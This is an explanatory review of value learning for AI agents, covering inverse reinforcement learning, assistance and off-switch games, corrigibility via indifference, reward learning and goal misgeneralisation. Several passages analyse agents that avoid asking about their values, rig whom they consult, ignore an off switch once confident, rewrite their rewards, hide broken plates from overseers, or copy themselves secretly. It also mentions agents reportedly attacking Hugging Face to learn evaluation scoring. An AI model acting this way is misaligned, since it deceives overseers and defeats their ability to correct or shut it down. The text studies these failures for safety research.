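The first three need only a program for the person's behaviour and a few extra lines. Any pair that fits must also generate that behaviour, so no rival can be much shorter. The true pair is probably longer, because it has to specify exactly how biased the person is, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this only as a conjecture. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine, and the pair would have to include the size of both effects. The fourth pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, because reversing two signs would add almost nothing to the true pair's length even if the true pair were the simplest of all.

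The result depends on the programming language. The argument would fail in a language that expressed the true pair as a single character, but designing that language would require already knowing the true pair. Simplicity still fails to identify the pair when it is measured by running time as well as length, at least in the variants that Armstrong and Mindermann examined.

A more serious objection is that people infer one another's values all the time, and often agree. If a guest drops a plate, nobody concludes that the guest wanted to break it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these "normative assumptions", and hope that a small set of them would be enough for a machine to infer the rest. But people don't always agree. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians gave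 systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has calculated that Bob is unlikely to hold both tens. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has taken his confidence as a sign that he holds them. These opposite goals lead to the same move, but there is also evidence besides behaviour.

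Someone who could read the algorithm in Alice's head would see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when her chances are good or bad. This works only if the observer knows which part of the algorithm represents the cards, which is the same difficulty as finding "plate" inside a learned world model. Most people would learn what Alice wants by watching her on other evenings, but they would be using their normative assumptions to interpret what they saw.

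The argument applies to a learner that starts with nothing except a preference for simplicity, so it does not show that IRL is useless. Practical methods start with much more. Assuming that people are roughly Boltzmann-rational rules out all four false pairs in most cases, but the assumption is false in detail, which leads back to Skalse and Abate's problem. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried a middle course by learning the behavioural model from data in a separate step, but Skalse and Abate report that this ran into considerable practical difficulties.

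### A complete utility function or a single task

*What is ambitious value learning?* defines ambitious value learning as learning a utility function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI system can maximise it and do better for people than they could do for themselves. Imitation, by contrast, can at best match human performance. The essay considers whether ambitious value learning could work even with unlimited computing power and data, including records of how people given false memories of their lives would behave in any simulated environment.

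More data would not remove the need for a model of human error. Paul Christiano argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation doesn't show which actions are mistakes. An agent that treats none of them as mistakes will do no better than the person. To improve on the household's way of clearing the table, the robot has to decide whether people there carry plates one at a time because they value the plates or because they misjudge the risk of breaking them.

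One suggestion in the discussion below the essay is to trust what people say about how they want their lives to go and to treat everything else they do as possibly mistaken. The reply is that this model of error is better than most but could still be wrong. For instance, people say they want freedom from manipulation, but some of them might be better off if they let an AI argue with them about their values. The discussion also raises the possibility that people have no fixed values to infer, because the order in which someone hears two convincing moral arguments may change the life goals they end up with.

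Learning what someone wants in a narrow task requires much less. If the robot will only ever choose between carrying plates singly and stacking them, with the usual risks, it only needs to learn whether the plates are worth more than 10.5 points, not whether they are worth 11 or 300. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Skalse and Abate likewise allow that a behavioural model might be free of error in a very narrow domain. The designer can also check a narrow result by watching what the robot does. These reassurances no longer hold when the robot gets a new task, a new kitchen or a much larger choice of plans, and a capable planner tends to have that larger choice.

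### Outcomes that nobody has ever chosen

When an agent can choose from more plans, some will lead to outcomes about which the household has never shown a preference. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. For example, he would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had the chance to show this by running away from one. Statistics about other people can help predict such preferences, as they do for music recommendations, but are least reliable for personal situations and unprecedented disasters.

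His proposed solution is to infer values from other values. He is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because almost everyone values their health and knows what scorpions do. If $r(o)$ is the value an outcome $o$ has in itself, its total value is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o,x_i),$$

where the impact on another outcome $x$ is the difference that $o$ makes to its expected value in the person's world model:

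$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Impact}(o,x) = {}&\big[V(x)P(x\mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid o)\big] \\ &- \big[V(x)P(x\mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x\mid \neg o)\big].\end{aligned}$$

In his main example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 points to her, and that she believes the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is then worth −4 − (−10) = 6 points, even if it has no value in itself. The robot could use the same calculation for a shelf where nobody has ever put the plates. If the household would expect the shelf to add 10 percentage points to the risk of breakage, and the plates are worth 30 points, putting them there is worth −3.

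De Font-Reaulx thinks IRL tends to miss this structure. After watching Miriam get her injection, a learner might conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. This is the same confusion of means with ends that can spoil rewards learned from comparisons. As with other ambiguities, different rewards explain her choice equally well, here a reward of 6 for being vaccinated and a penalty of 100 for having the flu. If a new strain makes the vaccine useless, an agent maximising the first reward would still get the injection, while one minimising the penalty would not.

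De Font-Reaulx's proposal is an argument with a formula, and he reports no experiments. The robot has to know some of the household's basic values already. The formula can't supply them, because nothing about health or money would reveal that one of the plates belonged to a grandmother. The robot also has to take the probabilities from the person's world model, which may be less accurate than its own. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they believe it is harmless. He leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke or act on what they would want if they knew the risks.

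## Planning under uncertainty about the values

After reading a formula, studying comparisons or watching the household for a few evenings, the robot may still not know how much the plates matter. It could plan using only the most probable utility function, or it could keep a probability for each candidate and choose the plan with the highest expected utility across all of them.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, called agents of the second kind value learners. The designer doesn't supply the utility function, only a rule for what counts as evidence about it. If $e$ is everything that has happened so far, the agent takes the action

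$$\arg\max_a \sum_h P_1(h \mid e,a) \sum_u P_2(u \mid h)\,u(h).$$

Here $h$ is a complete history up to some final time, $P_1$ comes from the agent's world model, and $P_2(u \mid h)$ is the probability that $u$ is the right utility function given that history. The agent therefore evaluates each possible future using the probabilities it would assign to utility functions at the end of that future.

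Suppose the robot thinks the plates are equally likely to be worth 30 points or nothing. It can ask the household, which takes half a minute and always gets a true answer.

| Plan | Score if the plates are worth 30 | Score if they are worth nothing | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry them singly | 6.7 | 7 | 6.85 |
| Carry them in a stack | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Bin them | −20.5 | 9.5 | −5.5 |
| Ask, then pick the best plan | 6.2 | 9 | 7.6 |

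The robot asks, as it would whenever its probability that the plates matter was between about 2% and 80%. Above 80%, the answer would probably only confirm the careful plan, and switching to a faster one would gain at most 2.5 points. The lower limit is close to zero because binning valuable plates scores 27.2 points lower than carrying them one at a time, so even a small chance that they matter justifies taking half a minute to ask.

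This works only because the robot scores its later actions by the values it will have by then. If it scored them by its present 50–50 mixture, asking would lead with equal chance to the careful plan, at 6.85, or the bin, at −5.5. Subtracting the half-minute spent asking leaves an average of about 0.2, so the robot would not ask. *Value learners & wireheading*, an essay on Dewey's proposal, gives a similar example of a drone that must deliver a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work. The drone's present mixture of goals rates both addresses equally, so it has no reason to find out where the person is. Judging the future by the present reward function protects an agent against tampering, but it would also stop this agent from learning.

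### Thinking about one's own values

An agent can also be unsure of its values because it has not thought them through. London and Mohseni (2025) prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that thinking them through has positive expected value. I. J. Good similarly showed in 1967 that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility.

In their model, thinking splits a broad option into more specific ones. "Put the plates away" might turn out to include a low shelf and a high shelf. Suppose the agent values the broad option at 6, and expects that after reflection it will value one shelf at 8 and the other at 4, with no idea yet which is which. Committing to the broad option gets the average, 6, while reflecting first gets 8. In general, if the specific options turn out to be worth $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the broad one would have led to the first with probability $q$, then

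$$\mathbb{E}[\max(u_1,u_2)] > \mathbb{E}[q u_1 + (1-q)u_2] = U_0,$$

where $U_0$ is the present value of the broad option. The inequality holds because the better of two different numbers always exceeds their average.

London and Mohseni assume the equality on the right, which requires an agent's present valuation to match the valuation it expects to hold after reflection, so it can't foresee being persuaded in a particular direction. The agent must also be uncertain about the result of reflection, and the decision to reflect must itself carry no information. If each round of reflection subtracts a fixed number of points and the gains shrink towards zero, the best policy is to continue until the next gain is smaller than the deduction. With gains of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 points and a deduction of 0.4 points per round, the agent should reflect three times, for a net gain of 2.3 points.

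The gain in the theorem is defined by the agent's own standards, so the theorem doesn't imply that the refined values will be good for anyone else. It also doesn't apply to an agent that can steer its reflection towards a convenient answer.

### When the agent can influence the answer

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses an example called "Cake or Death" to show how an agent that is uncertain about its values can have a reason to avoid learning them. The agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or kill people, and each cake or death scores 1 if that view is right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmer first. It knows from earlier observations that the answer will be "cake", so if it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will still consider the two views equally likely, and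 causing three deaths will have an expected score of ½ × 3 = 1.5. The agent therefore avoids asking.

If cake were the easier option, the agent would have just as much incentive to get someone to confirm cake. A capable agent could ask when people are tired, phrase the question in a leading way, or threaten them.

This agent uses Dewey's formula correctly. The fault is in its rule for updating values, which leaves it at 50–50 even though it already knows what the answer would be. Armstrong's remedy begins with a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. If $C(u)$ means that $u$ is the correct utility function, then for every action $a$,

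$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(C(u)\mid a)\big] = P(C(u)).$$

The agent may expect to change its mind, but not in a direction it can predict. If it knows it will conclude that the answer is "cake", it must already believe that.

An agent can pass even this test and still avoid asking. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before acting. If it doesn't ask, it will make three of the easier thing and score 1.5 on average. If it asks, it knows it will be told that the harder thing is the right choice, so it will make one of that and score 1. It therefore prefers not to ask, even though the probabilities that cake or death is right each stay at 50% in expectation, as the test requires. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact $h$, such as "cake is easy". He did not know how to build an agent that satisfies this stronger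 condition, and thought it might be too strict to be useful.

Armstrong returned to the problem with Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020). They call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of actions can shift the reward function it expects to end up with. Suppose the robot adopts the opinion of the first person it asks. The grandmother will say the plates matter, and her teenage grandson will say they don't. The robot gets a higher score by asking the grandson, because it can then score 9.5 for the bin.

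A learning process is uninfluenceable if it works only by discovering facts that the agent's actions can't change. For example, the designer could define the plates' value as whatever the household wrote on a note yesterday. The robot can read the note or ask people about it, but it can't change what the household wrote. If the grandson would give the same answer whatever is written on the note, namely that the plates don't matter, then his answer is not evidence about the note and the robot's belief doesn't change. The drawback is that the household may have made a mistake, or may change its mind tomorrow.

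A riggable process can make an agent choose a plan that is worse by every standard it is considering. Suppose the robot can only carry the plates one at a time, which is worth 6.7 if the plates matter and 7 if they don't. The grandmother is about to say they matter. The robot could instead spend six extra seconds reaching the grandson, who would say they don't. This detour lowers the scores to 6.6 and 6.9, but it also makes the grandson's opinion the standard. The robot therefore counts 6.9 instead of 6.7 and makes the detour.

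*Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing such designs by asking whether the agent would gain expected utility from pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. As a remedy, the essay proposes predicting changes in the agent's values with a model that leaves out the agent's influence on them. The model would be wrong, but it would remove the incentive to press the button.

Approximating Dewey's formula causes another problem. The formula looks ahead to a fixed final time, while a practical planner looks, say, ten steps ahead and moves that limit forward with every step. Because the planner counts only outcomes within its current ten steps, it has a reason to make itself look only nine steps ahead at the next step, and eight at the one after.

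### Making the agent indifferent to correction

Armstrong's other proposal does not use probabilities over values. The agent maximises one utility function $u$ until it receives a signal to switch to another, $v$. At that point its utility becomes

$$v - \mathbb{E}(v \mid u\to v) + \mathbb{E}(u \mid u\to u),$$

where $u\to v$ means that the switch happens and $u\to u$ that a random device blocks it, which is extremely unlikely. The two added terms are constants that compensate the agent for the change.

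The robot whose household is about to add the missing plate term expects 9.5 points before the correction and 6.7 after it. With compensation, its expected total after the correction is 6.7 − 6.7 + 9.5 = 9.5, the same as without the correction, so it has no reason to avoid the household or seek it out. Once it has the new formula, the constants don't affect its choices, and it carries the plates one at a time.

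Indifference also causes problems, because the robot has no reason to protect the device that delivers corrections and might take it apart for materials. It would also sacrifice anything its later values might favour in exchange for a tiny gain now, so it could hurry to bin the plates before the correction arrives.

### Assistance games

In the examples so far, people only answer questions. An assistance game treats the person as a second player who acts in the same environment. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced the idea as "hidden-goal MDPs", and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed it in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define the shared objective as

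$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right],$$

where $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the human and the robot, and $\theta$ represents the goal. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows $\theta$. The human's policy $\pi_H$ can depend on it, while the robot's policy $\pi_R$ depends only on what the robot has seen.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the household acts as if nobody were watching, but in an assistance game, people may benefit from acting in ways that teach the robot. For example, someone might pick up the grandmother's plate first and hold it with both hands, which takes longer but shows the robot which plate needs care. The robot also has a reason to ask, watch or wait when what it learns could change its plan.

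### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses a small game of this kind to study whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to allow it. The human knows the action's utility, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as Nature drawing the utility at random before the robot moves.

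Suppose the robot finds a box of old plates and considers taking it to a charity shop. Donating the plates is worth 10 points if the household has finished with them and −20 if they are a keepsake. If the robot is 80% sure that the household has finished with them, acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it waits for the household to decide, and the household always decides correctly, the robot donates the plates only when they are unwanted. Keeping them is worth 0, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

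If the household makes the wrong decision with probability $\epsilon$ in either case, waiting is worth $8(1-\epsilon) - 4\epsilon = 8 - 12\epsilon$. The robot then prefers to wait only if $\epsilon$ is below one-third.

| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Wait, no human errors | Wait, 10% errors | Wait, 40% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
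| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

With a human who never errs, waiting is always at least as good as the alternatives, because

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

*The Off-Switch Game* derives the robot's incentive to wait from the assumptions that the human is somewhat rational and that the robot is uncertain about what the human wants. The table shows how these assumptions interact. At 80% confidence, the robot still waits for a household that errs one time in ten. At 98%, it acts without waiting for that household, and would wait only if the error rate were below about 4%.

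### When the agent has nothing left to learn

The last row of the table leads to an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference. A value learner lets people correct it because their decisions contain information it lacks. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it no longer has that reason to defer, and any chance of human error becomes a reason to ignore the off switch.

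Uncertainty does not make an agent defer to people if they can't reduce it. Suppose the robot has heard everything the household has to say about the old plates. It knows that the household would stop it and has taken this into account, but still thinks there is an 80% probability that the household would be better off without the plates. Waiting is then worth 0 and acting is worth 4, so the robot acts.

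Defenders of assistance games can reply that a robot in this position should act. If its beliefs are well founded, the household gains 4 points on average from being overruled. But the robot's confidence also depends on its starting probabilities and its model of human error, and if either is wrong, it may be confident and mistaken. People want an off switch mainly for that case. Skalse and Abate's results on inverse reinforcement learning give little reason to expect that a slightly wrong model of people will lead the robot to infer only slightly wrong values.

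Another reply is that learning never finishes in practice, because people's wishes change and new situations come up. This is plausible for a household robot, but its deference would then depend on how much it still has to learn, and would weaken as it got better at predicting people. Armstrong's indifference avoids this, since compensation works the same way for an agent that is certain of its values, but it brings back the problems of a robot that has no incentive to keep its correction device working.

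Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how an overconfident robot can become impossible to correct, and offer a remedy for some games. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Goal A needs both new blocks at the side. Goal B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the human wants A and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the human acts as if alone reasons that someone who wants A would always do this, and someone who wants B would do it half the time. If its initial belief in A was $b$, its new belief is

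$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

When $b$ is 20%, this gives only 33%, so the robot adds its block on top and completes B. If the human starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side and again completes B. Whenever $b$ is below one-third, the human has no move that leads to A, no matter how rational the robot assumes people are.

The remedy is for the robot to assume that the human has thought about how the robot will interpret each move. A human who wanted B would then put a block on top, since a block at the side might suggest A. The robot therefore takes a block at the side as a clear sign of A, and completes A even if it initially thought it very unlikely.

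This partly answers the objection, because the human can still redirect a robot that is confidently wrong. The proof covers games in which each goal has its own signal and sending it carries no penalty, and it assumes nearly perfect rationality. It also doesn't help if the robot gives the true goal a probability of exactly zero. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts about robots that assume people are teaching when they may not be. They argue that people still have more control because the robot is more responsive, even if its model of them is inaccurate.

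*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to assistance games on different grounds. The robot in these games is unsure which utility function a person has, but it assumes they have one. If some human values can't be traded off against each other, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, the $\theta$ that the robot is trying to learn doesn't exist. London and Mohseni offer a partial solution. Dividing the options more finely sometimes reveals one that is best by every value involved, which an agent can choose without weighing the values against each other. They prove only that this is possible under certain conditions, so some conflicts will remain.

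### AssistanceZero

Early experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, because planning over every belief the assistant could hold takes too much computation. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger test in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. The assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the person's plan. Each of 1,100 positions can hold one of ten block types, counting air, which allows more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

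An assistant trained with PPO, the standard algorithm from the satiation experiments, learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. With the best of several modified versions of PPO, the assistant built 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays board games by tree search. A network reads the history of the game so far and produces four outputs:

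- the actions that look promising for the assistant
- the value of the present situation
- a probability for each block type at each position in the finished house
- a probability for each action the human might take next

The search picks an assistant action, samples a human action from the predictions, and computes the new state of the blocks. It then averages the reward over the predicted goals. If the network gives a 70% chance that a position needs stone, placing stone there has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Below 50%, the assistant should wait and watch unless the value estimate favors placing the block. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the search after training, the assistant did just as well, because the network had already learned to choose as the search did.

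The assistant also needs a realistic partner to train with. Simulated humans that maximised reward built much faster than real people and produced the worst assistants. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and trained networks to imitate them, but the networks built too slowly. The best model combined imitation with tree search and completed 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people.

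"AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games" compares its assistant with two assistants based on common ways of training language models. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, as an autocomplete program does. The other received further training to imitate an expert human assistant. In the user study, 16 participants each built one house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four were in random order, one alone and one with each of three assistants.

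| Assistant | Simulated human's actions | Share of house built by assistant | Participants' rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2% | – |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The simulated results are somewhat biased towards AssistanceZero, because it trained with the same simulated human. In the study with real people, which is better evidence, participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. For example, when a participant broke one or two blocks of a wall that was too high, it removed the other excess blocks.

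Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full training on human preferences. People would find it hard to compare the assistant's actions, since more than half are movements, such as a single step left or up. The experiments also measured only helpfulness. The builder's goal is a fixed plan and the assistant can't change the builder's mind, so the experiments don't test whether a more capable assistant would manipulate its user or accept being switched off.

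Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the chatbot completed it. Asking a clarifying question would then help the chatbot earn reward later in the conversation, and fooling the simulated user would earn no reward unless it also fooled the judge.

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible teamwork. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with such a guarantee, for games repeated $T$ times. In each round, the human sees the state of the world, and the assistant sees only the human's actions. The benchmark is $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward that the best pair of fixed policies would have earned. The total shortfall from this benchmark grows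 roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two players share a string of random numbers, the total grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds.

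## The value function the agent learns for itself

Most reinforcement-learning agents learn a value function from the rewards they receive. Unlike the robot in an assistance game, which treats the household's wishes as unknown and looks for evidence about them, these agents have no model of what anyone wants. The part of the agent that stores the value function is called the critic. If the planner uses the critic as its evaluator, the agent pursues whatever the critic has learned to rate highly.

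### Temporal-difference learning

The standard way to train a critic is to correct it a little after every step. If the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, the temporal-difference error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

and the critic changes its estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of that error:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta.$$

The error is positive when the reward and the critic's estimate of the new state together exceed the value the critic predicted before the step.

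Suppose the robot clears the table in three one-minute steps and breaks nothing. Its rewards are −1, −1 and 9, because each minute subtracts 1 and clearing the table adds 10. Rewards are not discounted, $\alpha$ is ½, and all estimates start at zero.

| | Full table | Two-thirds full | One-third full |
|---|---|---|---|
| After evening 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| After evening 2 | −1 | 1.5 | 6.75 |
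| After evening 3 | −0.25 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| Correct values | 7 | 8 | 9 |

On the second evening, the error at the middle step is −1 + 4.5 − (−0.5) = 4, so the estimate rises by 2, from −0.5 to 1.5. The first estimate gets worse before it improves, because the effect of the final reward moves back only one step per evening.

*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese. At first the mouse doesn't expect the cheese, and this prediction error raises the value it assigns to the sound. The paper cites a 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague as evidence that dopamine activity encodes this error.

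With a world model, the critic can also learn from simulated events. The model supplies $r$ and $s'$, and the update stays the same. After its first real evening, the robot could simulate the chore twice overnight and reach the third row of the table without handling any more plates. But if the model wrongly predicts that a stack never falls, the critic will learn from the simulations that the stack is worth 9 points instead of 3.

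Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds*, combined real and imagined experience in an agent called DWELL. One pretrained model of images and text serves as both world model and policy. The critic first trains on real rewards while the policy and world model stay fixed, since an untrained critic would misdirect the policy. The critic and policy then learn from imagined sequences, while new real experience keeps correcting the world model's predictions of states and rewards. Averaged over five visual environments, DWELL succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 18% for PPO and 28% for GRPO, two methods that don't use imagination. GRPO did much better in navigation, however, at 73% against DWELL's 39%. Li and colleagues warn that errors in predicted states and rewards can bias the learning, so improvement in imagination may not carry over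 to the real environment.

### Does the agent aim at reward?

The planner compares plans by the critic's current estimates, because it can't get a reward for a plan it hasn't carried out. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes describes such a system as an agent with desires plus a "little demon" that edits them. The demon compares the reward with what the agent expected and adjusts the desires to reduce the difference. It doesn't understand the world, so it follows simple rules, such as changing the value of whatever the agent was thinking about when the reward came. The whole system tends towards higher reward, but the planner pursues its current desires.

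Suppose the robot always trained in a kitchen with a white cupboard, and its critic learned to give 9 points to putting plates into a white box. In a new home the bin is white, so the robot puts the plates there. The reward for that step is 10 − 1 − 30 = −21, so the error is −21 − 9 = −30, and with $\alpha$ at ½ the estimate falls from 9 to −6. The robot won't repeat the mistake, but the estimate is corrected only after the plates have been thrown away.

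This is called goal misgeneralisation. The reward was right, but the agent learned a goal that matches it only in familiar situations. Continued learning usually corrects the mistake, unless the agent has already done something that can't be undone, such as rewriting its own reward function. It also doesn't correct the mistake if the critic wrongly rates something as bad and the agent therefore never tries it.

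*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) illustrates the second case with a person who refuses an addictive drug. Taking the drug would produce a high built-in reward in the brain, but the person has learned to see addiction as bad and acts on that learned value instead. Some people go further and take medication that makes alcohol or opioids less rewarding. This is sensible from the person's point of view, but a programmer who writes an agent's reward function will find the agent hard to control if it edits its rewards to suit its present values.

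In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner argued that people should not assume a trained agent wants reward. Rewards strengthen the computations that led to them, and nothing in that process requires the agent to represent reward. His argument was mainly about agents that learn a policy directly, without a planner. A planner that adds up predicted rewards is a harder case for the argument, because it does search for high scores. Byrnes replies that these scores still come from a learned model, so the agent aims at whatever that model rates highly. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner wrote that he had wasted thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking because he believed that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers.

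The order in which an agent learns things can affect whether it comes to want reward. Suppose the robot has learned that a clear table is worth 10 points, and then discovers an internal register that shows 10 whenever the table is clear. The critic already predicts the reward, so the prediction error is zero and the register gains no value. If the robot had known about both from the start, equal updates would have given each 5 points. It would then see some value in setting the register by hand, but more in also clearing the table. Byrnes calls this a weak wireheading drive, as opposed to caring only about the reward signal.

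In experiments, agents have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. During training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level had fitted the rewards equally well. In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained grid-world agents on levels where the agents fell furthest short of the best possible score. This made the agents more robust to the failure than training on random levels did, but it did not always prevent it. These experiments show which goal an agent's behaviour fits, but not whether the agent represents that goal internally.

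Another argument is that more varied training makes an agent more likely to aim at reward itself. A habit that earns reward in one game may be useless in the next, while asking "what gets rewarded here?" helps in all of them. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this with a mathematical toy model. In the model, enough variety in training makes such reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start, but the rarer it is, the more variety is needed. The model is simple, so its result is a hypothesis about real systems. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports that signs of motives resembling reward-seeking are starting to appear, and warns that similar motives may be just as plausible. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how their evaluation was scored, fit this description better than Turner's picture. But one incident, in agents built on language models,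 doesn't settle what a critic-based planner would aim for.

### A fixed cost and a learned critic

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an agent that keeps the built-in and learned parts of its evaluator separate. The planner searches the world model for actions with a low total cost,

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s).$$

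The designer fixes the intrinsic costs $\mathrm{IC}_i$, which are analogous to pain or hunger. The trainable critics $\mathrm{TC}_j$ learn to predict future intrinsic costs from past states in the agent's memory and the costs that followed them. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ for the current task.

Learning can't change the intrinsic costs, so LeCun would use them to set the agent's basic nature. For example, he suggests encouraging empathy by lowering the cost when the agent sees joy in people nearby. Byrnes objects that this leaves the main problem unsolved, because nobody knows which cost function would make an agent care about people. A cost that falls when the camera detects smiles would also reward collecting photographs of smiling people. Making the cost unchangeable protects it from the agent, but would also preserve a mistake like this.

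Byrnes's own account is close to LeCun's design. He thinks the human brain already works in roughly this way and that engineers may one day build AI on the same principles. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he divides the brain into three functions:

- a world model, which the cortex learns from scratch during a person's life
- learned values, which rate plans and thoughts, and which experience keeps updating
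- a built-in reward function, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good

On this view, even the desire for justice comes directly or indirectly from the built-in rewards. Byrnes offers several arguments for this. If MuZero's reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start to pursue justice. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting as well as aggression. And a model that only predicts sensory input learns what is the case, but what ought to be doesn't follow from that alone.

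Many scientists would dispute parts of this. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker think that much of the mind's structure is innate, and Byrnes says the learning algorithm he has in mind hasn't been invented yet. MuZero shows only that some reward is necessary, not how much of a person's adult values the reward determines.

Built-in drives can also change what an agent wants without retraining its critic. In the version that Byrnes finds most promising for safety, the learned part predicts dozens of specific results of a plan, such as how much food it will provide. A simple built-in formula combines these predictions, adding points for food when the body is hungry and subtracting them when it is full. A robot built this way could predict breakages, time and noise separately, and the household could raise the weight on noise when a baby is asleep. The designer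 would still have to choose what the robot predicts and train it so that each prediction measures what it is named for.

### Rewards that see only behaviour

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that nearly all present reward functions would eventually make a capable agent deceptive. By scheming he means pretending to cooperate while secretly looking for chances to do something very harmful. His argument can be set out in five steps:

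1. A "behaviourist" reward depends only on visible actions or on the state of the world. Game scores and most reward models trained on human judgements are of this kind.
2. No overseer catches every violation, so the agent sometimes breaks a rule and gains from it.
3. The rewards therefore support "follow the rules" only some of the time, but support "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" consistently.
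4. A capable learner can pick up the difference. MuZero's value function can already learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost is blue.
5. The lesson generalises from small violations to large ones. Secretly copying itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and computing power, would help an agent with almost any goal.

The table-clearing robot illustrates the second and third steps. Suppose it has broken the plates, and reporting this brings a penalty of 30. If it hides the pieces, the household finds them one time in five and imposes a penalty $p$. Hiding then loses $0.2p$ on average, so reporting the breakage is better only if $p$ is above 150. If the robot learns that people look under the sofa one time in a hundred, the penalty for hiding pieces there has to exceed 3,000. The robot also learns from each punishment where people look.

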